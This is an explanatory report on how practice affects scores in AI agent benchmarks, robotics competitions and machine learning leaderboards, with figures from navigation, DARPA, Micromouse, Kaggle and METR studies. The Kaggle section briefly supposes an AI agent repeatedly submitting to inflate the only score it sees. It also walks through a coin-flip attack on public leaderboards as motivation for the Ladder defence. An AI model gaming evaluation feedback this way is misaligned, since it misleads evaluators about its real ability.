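Pre-exploration raised one method's score by 17.4 points and the other's by 12.4, but the two agents practised under different rules. In *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2018) had their agent explore new buildings and imitate its own best past decisions. According to *Active Visual Information Gathering for Vision-Language Navigation* (2020), that agent was given instructions to practise with, but not the correct routes. Tan and colleagues used only the buildings. Their system picked routes through them, had a second model write directions for each route, and trained the agent on the results. PREPING's invented tasks use much the same idea, seven years later.

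Beam search had the highest success rates, but at a price that would be absurd for a real robot. The Speaker-Follower agent travelled an average of 1,257 metres per instruction with beam search and about 15 metres in a single run. The leaderboard made this visible with a second measure, success weighted by path length:

score = success × (shortest route ÷ route taken)

An agent that reaches its goal in 12.5 metres when the shortest route is 10 gets 0.8 for that instruction, while one that walks 1,000 metres gets 0.01. Beam-search entries scored only 0.01 or 0.02 on this measure. The challenge's rules didn't let an agent submit only the best of several attempts. *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* (2019) worked around this rule by recording the whole search as one long walk, in which the agent went down each route, turned back and finished on the one it preferred.

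Pre-exploration made agents look far more efficient, partly because some researchers didn't count the distance travelled while exploring. Tan and colleagues left that distance out to make their result comparable with Wang and colleagues', and their agent's average path was under ten metres. *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) included a full tour of the building in the recorded path. Neither choice suits every use. A household robot tours the home once and then works there for years, so its owner would want to divide the tour's length among thousands of errands.

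Improvements to the agents eventually raised scores more than practice had, so that a new agent entering a building for the first time beat older agents that had practised there. *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) reports that its new single-run agent succeeded 80% of the time on the leaderboard of July 28, 2023. The three leading pre-explored entries had reached 68%, 70% and 73%, the best beam-search entries 78%, and people 86%.

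The leaderboard compares different agents, so it can't show whether practice had stopped working. Testing that would have required letting the 2023 agent explore the test buildings too, although at 80% success it had less room to improve than the 2018 agents. Researchers continued to see a use for exploring first. *RREx-BoT* (2023) listed pre-explored results separately on another navigation benchmark and demonstrated its system on a real robot, which toured a building before searching for objects.

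### When practice helps, does nothing or harms

Practice helps most when the environment has rules that an agent couldn't guess and wouldn't easily find during the task. One DABStep question depends on how a payment company groups merchants by fraud rate. The merchant in the question had a rate of 9.92%, which puts it in the top group, starting at 8.3%. A studying agent had written the groups down, and with those notes the solver answered correctly in all three attempts. Without notes it failed all ten attempts, once because it made up a group starting at 9%. The same studying system added 18.5 points on DABStep's hard questions but only 1.5 on the easy ones, where the solver already scored 79.

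Practice does little when the agent can quickly find the information by itself, as the coding agents apparently could, or when the work is difficult for other reasons. In APEX-Agents, all four studying systems raised scores on the legal projects by 9 to 14 points, but changed scores on the investment-banking projects by at most one point. The solver passed only 8% of the banking tasks without study, so it had plenty of room to improve. Perhaps it could find the right spreadsheet but not do the analysis, in which case an index of the files would not help.

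Practice lowers scores when the agent trusts notes that are wrong or incomplete. In one consulting task, the solver had to forecast a software company's revenue. The notes pointed it to general documents on pricing but didn't mention two images in the main folder that contained the figures it needed. It made up assumptions and arrived at $146 million, when the correct answer was $1,438 million. The solver failed all nine attempts with the notes, but succeeded in 6 of 10 without them, when it listed the folder and found the images. Even an accurate index can lower scores this way if it leads an agent to stop looking.

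When practice changes a model's weights, it may make the model worse elsewhere. After Tan and colleagues' navigation agent pre-explored new buildings, its success rate rose from 52.2% to 64.5% there but fell from 62.1% to 54.7% in the buildings where it had originally trained. Engländer and colleagues found a less obvious harm when they trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a wider range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the specialist passed 44.2% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for the other copy. With ten attempts at each task, however, the specialist solved 65.8% and the other copy 69.0%, because the specialist kept trying similar approaches. Whether the narrow practice appears to help therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

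## Practice rules in robotics and machine learning competitions

Competitions with prize money need exact rules about practice, because contestants will use whatever preparation the rules allow. The rules vary in what contestants may learn about the test, how soon before scoring they may learn it, and whether they lose points for doing so. Robotics organizers settled many of these questions long before anyone tested language-model agents, and one contest still uses rules much like those of a 1987 world final.

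### Charging for exploration

In Micromouse, a small robot must find its way from one corner of a maze to the centre. The maze has 16 by 16 squares, each 18 cm across. Under the *UK Micromouse Maze Solver Rules*, handlers give their robots to the officials before anyone sees the maze, and afterwards the handlers may not enter information about the maze or change the robot's strategy. The robot gets ten minutes and can make several runs, so it normally explores first and then uses its map to drive faster.

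These rules let the robot practise but charge for it:

score = run time + (search time ÷ 30) + penalty if the handler touched the robot

Search time runs from the robot's first start to the start of the run being scored, and lower scores are better. A robot that begins a 20-second run after four minutes in the maze scores 20 + 240 ÷ 30 = 28 seconds.

The power electronics conference APEC uses the same charge in its annual contest, with a two-second penalty for touching the robot. APEC (2026) published every completed run from this year's contest, which two robots decided on their second runs:

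| Robot | Run time | Search time | Charge for search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimus-5A | 6.946 s | 58.028 s | 1.93 s | 8.879 s |
| KOGUMA-CHAN.Mk3 | 6.462 s | 73.377 s | 2.45 s | 8.908 s |

KOGUMA-CHAN was almost half a second faster, but it had spent 15 seconds longer in the maze. The extra search time added 0.51 seconds to its score, and it lost by 0.029 seconds. Its third run was the fastest of the contest at 6.308 seconds, but by then it had been in the maze for two minutes and its handler had restarted it, which raised the run's score to 12.305 seconds.

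The same runs would have ranked differently under other contests' rules. Singapore Robotic Games' *Micromouse Competition* (1999) set the penalty at 1/60 of search time instead of 1/30. UKMARS's *UK Micromouse Classic Rules* have no search-time penalty and count the fastest of up to five runs. The table applies each rule to the 2026 results and adds a rule that scores only the first run.

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
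|---|---|---|---|
| First run only | Decimus-5A (19.6 s) | Biscuit 2 (29.9 s) | KOGUMA-CHAN (32.1 s) |
| Search time ÷ 30 (the actual rule) | Decimus-5A (8.88 s) | KOGUMA-CHAN (8.91 s) | PIGGY-ONE (13.4 s) |
| Search time ÷ 60 | KOGUMA-CHAN (7.7 s) | Decimus-5A (7.9 s) | PIGGY-ONE (11.0 s) |
| Exploration free | KOGUMA-CHAN (6.3 s) | Decimus-5A (6.4 s) | PIGGY-ONE (8.7 s) |

Any search penalty below about 1/32 would have reversed the top two places. PIGGY-ONE came third overall although its first run, at more than a minute, was the fifth fastest of the six robots that finished. But the builders designed their robots for the actual rule, and might have programmed them to search for longer if the penalty had been lower.

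Dividing search time by 30 spreads it over 30 runs, so the score is roughly the average time per run for a robot that explores once and then makes the same trip 30 times. An evaluator of AI agents could choose the divisor in the same way. If a company expects to give an agent 300 audits before it reorganizes its files, the score for each audit should include 1/300 of the agent's practice. ARC-AGI-3 counts every exploratory action in full, which is in effect the same as assuming that the agent will never need what it learned again.

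APEC also gives a separate prize for the fastest run. Evaluators who can't agree on a penalty for practice could similarly publish scores with and without one.

### Releasing the route at the last moment

Organizers can also limit practice by keeping the test secret until just before it starts. In its 2005 Grand Challenge, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 132 miles of desert in under ten hours. DARPA gave teams the route only two hours before the start, and had closed the surrounding area to them ten weeks earlier (DARPA, 2006). It had planned the same two-hour notice for the first race in 2004, according to its early rules. No vehicle finished the 2004 race, and the best covered about 7 miles.

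A well-equipped team could do a lot with DARPA's route file in two hours. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* describes the file as a list of 2,935 points with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. Many teams copied it to their vehicles unchanged. Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team had 21 people waiting in a mobile office, including 13 route editors and a statistician. Their software laid the route over satellite images, elevation models and laser scans that the team had collected while driving nearly 3,000 miles in the Mojave Desert. The editors then adjusted every bend and marked sections near gates and washouts as slow.

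The Red Team's two vehicles came second and third, averaging 18.6 and 18.2 miles per hour against 19.1 for Stanford's winner. The team's preparation didn't guarantee victory, though nobody knows how the vehicles would have done without it. Keeping the route secret stopped teams from rehearsing it but didn't make their preparation equal. Preparation would also be unequal if an evaluator gave every developer two hours with a new environment, since a large company could use that time far better than a student could.

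During the previous week, the teams had practised on a 2.5-mile course that DARPA built to choose the finalists. It had a narrow gate, a steep hill and a tunnel that blocked satellite signals. DARPA gave teams the route in advance and at least three attempts. Of 43 teams, 23 finished at least one run and five finished three. DARPA found that results on this course were highly correlated with results in the desert, which is some evidence that a score earned after practice can predict performance on an unfamiliar course. One exception was a vehicle called Mojavaton, which completed the qualifying course on the first run of the event but covered only 23 miles of the race. Mechanical reliability may also explain much of the correlation, since it matters equally on familiar and unfamiliar roads.

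In DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, driverless cars had to deal with traffic. Teams received a map of the roads two days before the final, but they learned which checkpoints to visit, and in what order, only five minutes before the start. They also knew what kind of roads to expect, because the eight-day qualifying event had taken place at the same former air base. This arrangement is close to giving an agent the environment without the tasks. DARPA wanted to stop teams from planning a mission in advance, but it saw no harm in the cars having a map, which human drivers usually have too. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course.

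In the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge, robots had to store and retrieve products, as they would in a warehouse. Teams knew some of the products well in advance but received others less than an hour before their run. They could therefore prepare a method for learning new objects quickly, but they couldn't spend months training on every object in the test. The rule suits a warehouse, where new products arrive all the time. Organizers who want a test to reflect a job can withhold the parts that change in that job and let contestants practise on the rest.

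RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots, similarly tests robots in both familiar and unfamiliar places. On the setup days before the competition, teams can map the test apartment and adjust their robots to it. Other tests take place somewhere the robot has no map of, such as a restaurant. A robot in somebody's home would have time to learn the rooms, but one that goes out with its owner would not have time to learn each new place. Separate results for the two kinds of test are more useful than a total, because a buyer may care about only one.

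### Rehearsing on a different course

Some organizers want contestants to rehearse the procedure without learning the test. DARPA tried several ways of doing this after the driverless car races.

The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge kept only one task secret. Crowe (2015) reported in *Watch 4 Robots Conquer a DARPA Finals Test Course* that the 24 finalists could try the obstacle course four days before the final began. Each robot then had an hour to complete eight tasks in a simulated disaster zone, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door and using tools. According to Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge*, seven tasks came from the previous round and the eighth was a surprise. The score therefore mostly measured how well robots performed tasks their teams had prepared for. One surprise task is enough to discourage teams from programming a fixed routine for the whole course, but it is a poor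 measure of how well a robot copes with surprises, since the robot might happen to find that task easy. An evaluator who also wants to measure how robots handle tasks they haven't met before needs many surprise tasks and should score them separately.

An earlier, simulated round of the same challenge also provided for practice. DARPA's *VRC Rules* list a separate document on practice runs between qualification and the scored event.

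DARPA was much stricter about the Subterranean Challenge, in which teams sent robots to search tunnels, caves and underground rooms. The *Final Event Operations Guide* (2021) forbade teams to visit the venue, a cavern in Kentucky, or to contact its owners. Once teams arrived for the event, they could practise in two netted areas of about 30 by 12 metres, away from the course. Each team then made two half-hour preliminary runs, followed by a one-hour run that alone decided the ranking.

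The preliminary runs gave teams their first look at the course through their robots' sensors, but DARPA completely reconfigured it for the next day. A map from the first day would therefore have been little use on the second, but a team that had discovered that its robots slipped on the floor or lost radio contact around corners could still use that knowledge. Reconfiguring the course between practice and scoring is a simple way to let teams benefit from familiarity without rewarding memorization. It also takes much less work in software than in a cavern.

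The eight teams had to make their final runs one after another, so early teams could have told later ones about the course. DARPA kept the first four teams' crews apart from the others once they had finished, and isolated the last two teams before their turn. It also banned phones and monitored radio signals. The day after the last scored run, DARPA opened the course to the teams, and it set aside the next four days for further testing so that they could still learn from the course after scoring ended.

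DARPA's latest robotics competition, the Triage Challenge, ended in November 2026. Robots had to find people with simulated injuries and assess them without touching them. The *Systems Competition Rules* (DARPA, 2026) scheduled a March workshop where teams could make unscored runs on scenes similar to the final. Before a final run, teams would receive the coordinates of the course boundary and launch zone, but not the layout. DARPA also intended to vary the types of casualty. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland's RoboScout team won $1.5 million with drones and four-legged Spot robots.

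The workshop mattered more to teams that paid their own way, because the only human-subject data they could use was what DARPA supplied or let them collect at its events. Teams with DARPA funding could collect their own with the agency's approval. DARPA made this distinction because it couldn't supervise research on people by teams it had no contract with. All the teams were invited to practise, but they didn't all get the same amount of practice, and only the funded teams had to attend. In the last part of the final, the robots worked with human medics, and each team had at least an hour beforehand to show the medics its software. The score there depended partly on how well people had learned to use the robots.

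In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems had to find and repair security flaws in computer programs without human help. DARPA ran three unscored rounds before the scored final in 2025. An unscored round can reveal, while there is still time to fix it, that a system can't read the organizers' files or submits its repairs in the wrong format. A system with either fault will score nothing in the final, however good it is at finding flaws.

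### Practising on the track itself

A race can let everyone practise on the real track if its purpose is to find out who is fastest there. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported such a contest in 2023. Their system, Swift, flew a racing drone against three champion human pilots and won 15 of 25 races. The pilots had a week to practise on the track. Swift had practised in a simulation of the track, and its developers had corrected the simulation with data from real flights.

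Swift and the human pilots had both prepared for the track, so the result is good evidence that an AI system can beat expert pilots on a course both sides know. It doesn't show how Swift would do on a track that nobody had simulated for it. If the organizers had moved the gates on the morning of the race, they would have tested a different ability, and a human pilot might well have adapted sooner.

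A warm-up can also prepare the equipment without teaching the contestant much about the course. In the time trial of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a driverless car completes an out lap and a warm-up lap before the two laps that count. These first laps give the tyres time to warm and the car time to reach racing speed.

### Scoring the whole learning period

Machine learning competitions can allow far more attempts than a physical robot could withstand. OpenAI's 2018 Retro Contest asked developers to build programs that could learn new levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the benchmark behind the contest. Developers could train their programs as much as they liked on 47 levels. Each program then had one million timesteps, about 18.5 hours of game time, on each of 11 held-out levels. It could keep learning throughout,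 but it couldn't carry anything from one test level to another.

The program earned up to 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed. Its score was the average over all its *episodes*. An episode ended when the program completed the level, lost a life or had played for about five minutes. Bad early episodes therefore lowered the score, and a program that learned quickly would beat one that reached the same final standard more slowly.

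Averaging over episodes gives more weight to the periods when episodes are short. Suppose a program has one million timesteps. It spends the first half dying after 450 timesteps with 2,000 points, then masters the level and finishes it in 2,250 timesteps with 9,500 points. It plays about 1,111 bad episodes but only 222 good ones, so its average score is about 3,250, although it spent half its time playing almost perfectly. Weighting the two halves equally would give 5,750. An evaluator who scores a whole learning period has to choose between these averages, and the choice can matter as much as the length of the period.

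Nichol and colleagues compared two standard learning programs, PPO and Rainbow, with and without earlier training on the other levels:

| Player | Without training levels | With training levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 2,969 |
| JERK (replays its best moves) | 1,904 | – |
| People | – | 7,438 |

Practice on other levels more than doubled PPO's score but raised Rainbow's by only 8%, which put PPO ahead of Rainbow. The four human players practised on the training levels for two hours, then played each test level for one hour. They scored more than twice as high as the best program.

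JERK doesn't use the screen image. It tries simple movements, records which sequences of button presses earned the most points, and repeats the best ones more and more often. Although this is just memorization, it beat PPO without earlier training. The designers had tried to make replay harder by giving each action a 25% chance of taking effect one frame late, but that evidently didn't remove the advantage. The design did make a sequence memorized on one level worthless on the next, so JERK had to start again each time.

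The learning track of the General Video Game AI competition separated practice from scoring more sharply. In its first edition, in 2017, a program had a limited time to learn a game on three of its levels, and the organizers then scored it on two others. Within that time, it could fail any number of times without losing points. The score therefore measured only how well the program played after practice, whereas the Retro Contest's average also reflects how few mistakes a program made while learning.

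### How a leaderboard leaks the test

Contestants can also practise on a test without seeing its answers if they receive a score for each attempt. Kaggle, a company that has hosted machine learning competitions since 2010, gives contestants unlabelled examples, such as photographs to classify, and keeps the correct labels secret. Contestants submit a list of guesses, and the website returns a score.

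Suppose the hidden set contains 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 lists of coin flips. Each list gets about half the answers right, but by chance some score 52% and others 48%. The contestant keeps every list that scored above half and reverses every answer in the lists that scored below it, so each list is now slightly better than chance on this test. The contestant then answers each question the way most of the lists do. This final submission will get about 60% right, and with 400 lists it would get about 69%. The contestant would still get 50% on new questions, having learned only about these 1,000 answers.

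Honest contestants can fit their programs to the leaderboard's test data by accident. If they try many small changes to a program and keep those that raise the score, some of the changes will have helped only by luck. The leaderboard then shows steady progress that partly disappears on fresh data.

Kaggle's main protection is to split the hidden labels into two parts. One part produces the *public leaderboard* shown during the competition, and the other produces the *private leaderboard*, which determines the final ranking. Kaggle also limits how often contestants can submit and how precisely it reports their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) points out that the private part makes the final ranking more reliable but does not prevent inflated scores on the public leaderboard. Those scores may mislead anyone who reads them, including the contestants.

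### The Ladder method

Blum and Hardt's proposed remedy is to reveal a new score only when it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. The organizer chooses a step, such as one percentage point. If a submission's error rate is lower than the posted rate by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new rate, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it keeps showing the old rate.

| Submission | Actual error rate | Posted error rate |
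|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 19.6% | 20% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 20% |
| 4 | 18.7% | 19% |

The contestant can't tell whether the second submission was slightly better than the first or the third slightly worse. This defeats the coin-flip attack, which depends on such small differences. With 1,000 questions, the scores of random lists typically vary by about 1.6 points, so a step of five points would hide almost all of these differences.

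The method works because the posted score can change only a limited number of times. With a step of one percentage point, it can improve at most about 100 times between 100% error and zero, however many submissions the contestant makes. All the others reveal only that they weren't good enough. Blum and Hardt prove that for k submissions and n test examples, a suitable step keeps the leaderboard's error, with high probability, to at most the order of

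(log k ÷ n)^(1/3)

An ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, this error becomes ten times as large, while the Ladder's bound rises by only about 26%. Blum and Hardt also tested both under a deliberate attack, and the Ladder's scores stayed nearly accurate while the ordinary leaderboard's quickly became inflated.

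This protection gives contestants less feedback. Someone who makes ten real improvements of 0.3 points may see no change for several submissions. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step automatically by testing whether an improvement is statistically significant. When they applied it to the submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking was very close to Kaggle's own, and the differences were not significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the method does little harm when there is little overfitting to prevent.

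The guarantee is much weaker for tests as small as many agent benchmarks. With 200 tasks and 100 submissions, the expression above comes to 0.28 even before any constants, so the theory alone can't rule out an error of many percentage points. A better method couldn't reduce this greatly, because Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √((log k)/n), which is 0.15 in this example.

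The Ladder also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if one contestant has M accounts, the number of test examples needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly in proportion to M ÷ ε³, so ten accounts require about ten times as many examples as one. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of each contestant, so that a new account brings no advantage.

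### Overfitting across Kaggle competitions

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence that contestants had substantially overfit to the public leaderboards. In most competitions, submissions that did well on the public part of the test data also did well on the private part, even after contestants had seen many public scores.

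This is reassuring about ordinary contestants, who know that the private ranking decides the prize and have no reason to attack the public one, but less so about AI agents in a practice period. An agent may be trying to raise the only score it can see, and it can submit far more often than a person. EdgeBench bases its feedback and final scores on the same hidden criteria and reports scores to a fraction of a point, so it could benefit from a rule like the Ladder's, or from a second set of criteria that the marking system uses only once.

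Kaggle's test sets are also usually much larger than those of agent benchmarks, so scores improve by luck less often. The study therefore supports reusing a large test with a private part, but gives little support for letting agents repeatedly check their work against a few dozen hidden tasks.

### Which reasons apply to AI agents

Safety is a good reason to hold a trial before the scored attempt, for software as well as robots. DARPA required teams to demonstrate their emergency stops before joining even the Triage Challenge workshop, because a robot can hurt someone just as badly in an unscored run. The equivalent for an AI agent is to confirm, before practice begins, that the evaluator can stop the agent and that the environment is closed.

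Setup faults are just as common in software. Teams in the Subterranean Challenge had half an hour before each scored run to connect their equipment to the organizers' systems. An agent may need a similar check that its tools respond, its permissions are correct and its answers reach the marking program. But the need for this check justifies very little practice access, because the evaluator can run it in a dummy environment with one trivial task. Even a test of how an agent handles an unfamiliar environment can include such a check, since it reveals nothing about that environment.

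Fairness matters in agent tests too, and it requires more than giving everybody the same document at the same time. The Red Team made more of its two hours than its rivals could because it had prepared for them over many months. Evaluators who want to compare models rather than their developers' wealth need to limit how much contestants spend on practice as well as how long it lasts. They should also stop information from passing between contestants. If one developer receives full records of its agent's attempts and another takes the test a month later, the records can give the second developer information about the test, as the first teams' crews might have done for later teams in Kentucky.

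A Micromouse robot gets seven or ten minutes in the maze partly because many robots must share it in one evening, and its batteries and motors limit it further. A software environment, by contrast, can run day and night without wearing out. Evaluators who copy a short practice period from robotics may therefore impose a limit that has no basis in the agent's real work. Computing still costs money, but that is a reason to limit spending rather than minutes.

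A robot can't repeat a run exactly, because its wheels slip and its sensors give slightly different readings each time. This gives physical competitions an advantage over software, which can behave identically on every attempt, so that a recorded list of actions may work perfectly. Software competitions therefore have to add variation deliberately. The Sonic benchmark did this by delaying button presses, and changing the layout between attempts would be a stronger measure.

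The largest difference between AI agents and robots is that agents are easy to copy. APEC will allow only one robot per handler in 2027, so ten minutes of exploration is a real limit. A thousand copies of an AI agent could each explore for ten minutes and combine their notes, gaining almost a week of experience in that time. Practice limits for agents should therefore cover the total number of actions or tokens used by all copies. The Sonic benchmark did this in effect, since it allowed several copies of a level to run at once but fixed the total number of timesteps.

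Copying also solves some problems that robotics organizers can't avoid. An evaluator can give every contestant an identical environment at the same time, so nobody has to wait in isolation for a turn. It can also test one copy of an agent with practice and another without. Robotics organizers can't make that comparison with a single team after it has practised, because its engineers would remember what they had learned.

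### The rules side by side

| Competition | What contestants can learn before scoring | When | Cost to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micromouse, APEC | The maze, through the robot's own exploration | During its seven minutes | 1/30 of search time |
| Micromouse, UKMARS | The same | During its ten minutes | None |
| DARPA Grand Challenge, 2005 | The exact route | Two hours before | None |
| DARPA Urban Challenge, 2007 | The road map, then the mission | Two days before, then five minutes before | None |
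| DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2015 | The course and seven of eight tasks | Rehearsal four days before | None |
| Subterranean Challenge, 2021 | Conditions in the cavern, but not the final layout | Preliminary runs in the same week | None in the final ranking |
| DARPA Triage Challenge, 2026 | Similar scenes, but not the final layout | Workshop eight months before | None |
| RoboCup@Home | The test apartment, but not the outside venues | Setup days | None |
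| Amazon Robotics Challenge, 2017 | Some objects early, others late | Last objects under an hour before | None |
| Swift drone race | The whole track | A week of practice for the human pilots | None |
| Retro Contest, 2018 | Each held-out level, by playing it | During one million timesteps | Every episode counts |
| General Video Game AI, learning track | Three levels of the game, but not the two scored ones | Learning phase | None |
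| Kaggle | Scores on the public part of the test | Throughout the competition | None, but overfitting can lower the private score |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 | The procedure and the kind of task | Three unscored rounds | None |

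## Comparing agents and people who practised differently

An evaluator can control how long each agent practises in the test environment, but usually can't find out how much it practised during training, because AI companies rarely publish their training data. Even if every agent gets the same practice period, or none at all, one may have done thousands of similar tasks in training and another hardly any. The gap between their scores then reflects preparation as well as ability.

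### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, distinguish this problem from contamination, which is widely considered wrong. A model has trained on the *test task* if its developers used what they knew about the kind of test it would face, even if it never saw the test itself. Developers can do this without breaking any rule. They might add many other multiple-choice questions to the training data because popular benchmarks are multiple-choice, or, less directly, try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that does best on benchmarks.

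Agent developers also check their training tasks for contamination by test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing each of 1,535 command-line tasks made for training agents with 3,251 test items, including those of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. Such a check can show that an agent hasn't seen the test, but the agent has still practised on 1,535 similar tasks, and its rivals may not have.

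To find out how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not been separately trained as assistants. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and about 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power.

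Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

They also created the gap deliberately by giving some copies of the older models a single round of this training. These copies outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer models had. Giving both groups more training removed the lead.

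Another experiment makes contamination an unlikely explanation. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, evaluators usually check which of four endings a model considers most likely, without showing it the list. Newer and older models did about equally well in this format, but the newer models were well ahead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the endings as options. If the newer models had memorized the answers, they should have led in both formats. On MMLU, their lead disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more.

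The correction also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. The comparison shows that unequal practice can produce a large gap between models that are about equally good after the same training. But these are old models, and the comparison holds computing power constant, so newer models in general may still be better.

### Equal training and agreement between rankings

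If unequal practice distorts rankings, equal practice should make model rankings more similar across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate version of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 in total, using questions that were not in the final test.

They measured agreement between two rankings with *Kendall's tau*:

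τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Equal training raised the average score from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before the training and 88% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

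For base models, the ranking after the extra training seems to reflect something the models already had, rather than an order the training imposed. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring how well the models, without the extra training, predicted new text from 2025, which none of them could have seen. The base models' ranking on this test agreed well with their rankings after the extra training (0.78). The agreement was much weaker (0.51) for models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

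The improvement may be smaller for the choices buyers face. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it is easier to tell a very small model from a large one than to rank models of similar strength. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks with anomalies in training, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models, which may have made the method look more reliable than it is.

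Equal training needs suitable practice material, which many benchmarks don't provide. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that the choice of material could change a model's score on a mathematics test by more than 16 points. Their alternative uses one question with its answer, then lets the model practise on the test questions without answers. The model answers each question several times, and the training rewards the most common answer. Although practising on the scored tasks could easily have led to memorization, models that practised on half of the questions did almost as well on the other half.

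After equal practice, specially trained mathematics models lost almost all of their average 27-point lead over their base model. Models that had learned from the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. Because equal practice removes some leads but not others, a lead that remains is better evidence of ability.

The correction might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* models them as players in a game who decide how much to train for a benchmark. Under today's rules, the game has no *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy. If the evaluator trains every model before testing it, under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank in order of underlying quality.

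### Applying the correction to agents

Both results come from tests of knowledge and reasoning, and neither Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested agents that act in an environment. Epoch AI gives every model the same eight learning games in EBR-bench, but the benchmark uses only one game, so it can't show whether equal practice makes rankings agree across environments. To find out, someone would have to rank the same set of agents in a dozen or more environments, with and without equal practice, and compare how well the rankings agree in each case.

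Retraining every agent would be expensive, and most companies don't let outsiders retrain their best models. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) proposes a way to test unfinished models on agent tasks without training each version first, because that training would change the model under test.

Agents do have an option that the models in these studies lacked, because they can practise in the environment and keep notes. This works even when nobody outside the company can touch the weights. But the practice has to be long enough. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models generally needed a good deal of extra training before the comparison was fair. Suppose two agents audit the pharmaceutical company's suppliers, and only one of them has trained on similar companies. These scores are invented:

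| Practice given to both agents | Trained on similar companies | No such training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 2 hours | 64% | 52% | 12 points |
| 50 hours | 68% | 67% | 1 point |

An evaluator who stopped after two hours would conclude that the first agent was better by 12 points, even though most of that lead came from its head start. If the gap had stayed at 12 points after 50 hours, the evaluator still couldn't be sure whether the first agent was more capable or its training had taught it something that couldn't be written in a notes file.

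### Newcomers and maintainers

Comparisons with people raise the same problem. METR rates agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical review, describes a version of this measure with 228 software tasks. How long people take depends heavily on whether they already know the code.

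In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR took real requests for changes to its own software and timed both the software's maintainers and outside contractors who had never worked on it. The maintainers graded the results from 0 to 1, where 1 meant they could accept the change as it was.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Grade for contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
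| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| Change a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Half of a two-part request (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. The smallest ratio is probably too low, because that contractor's work still needed changes before METR could use it. Four tasks from one codebase are too few for a reliable average, but the differences are large enough to show that the choice of people matters.

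Suppose an agent finishes the first task in 30 minutes and the second in 60, and both results are usable. The agent's times are invented, but the other times come from METR.

| | Agent | Contractor | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 30 min | 81 min | 5 min |
| Second task | 60 min | 113 min | 20 min |
| Total | 90 min | 194 min | 25 min |

The agent took 90 minutes. Its developer could truthfully announce that it works more than twice as fast as a professional programmer, even though it takes 3.6 times as long as METR's maintainers do.

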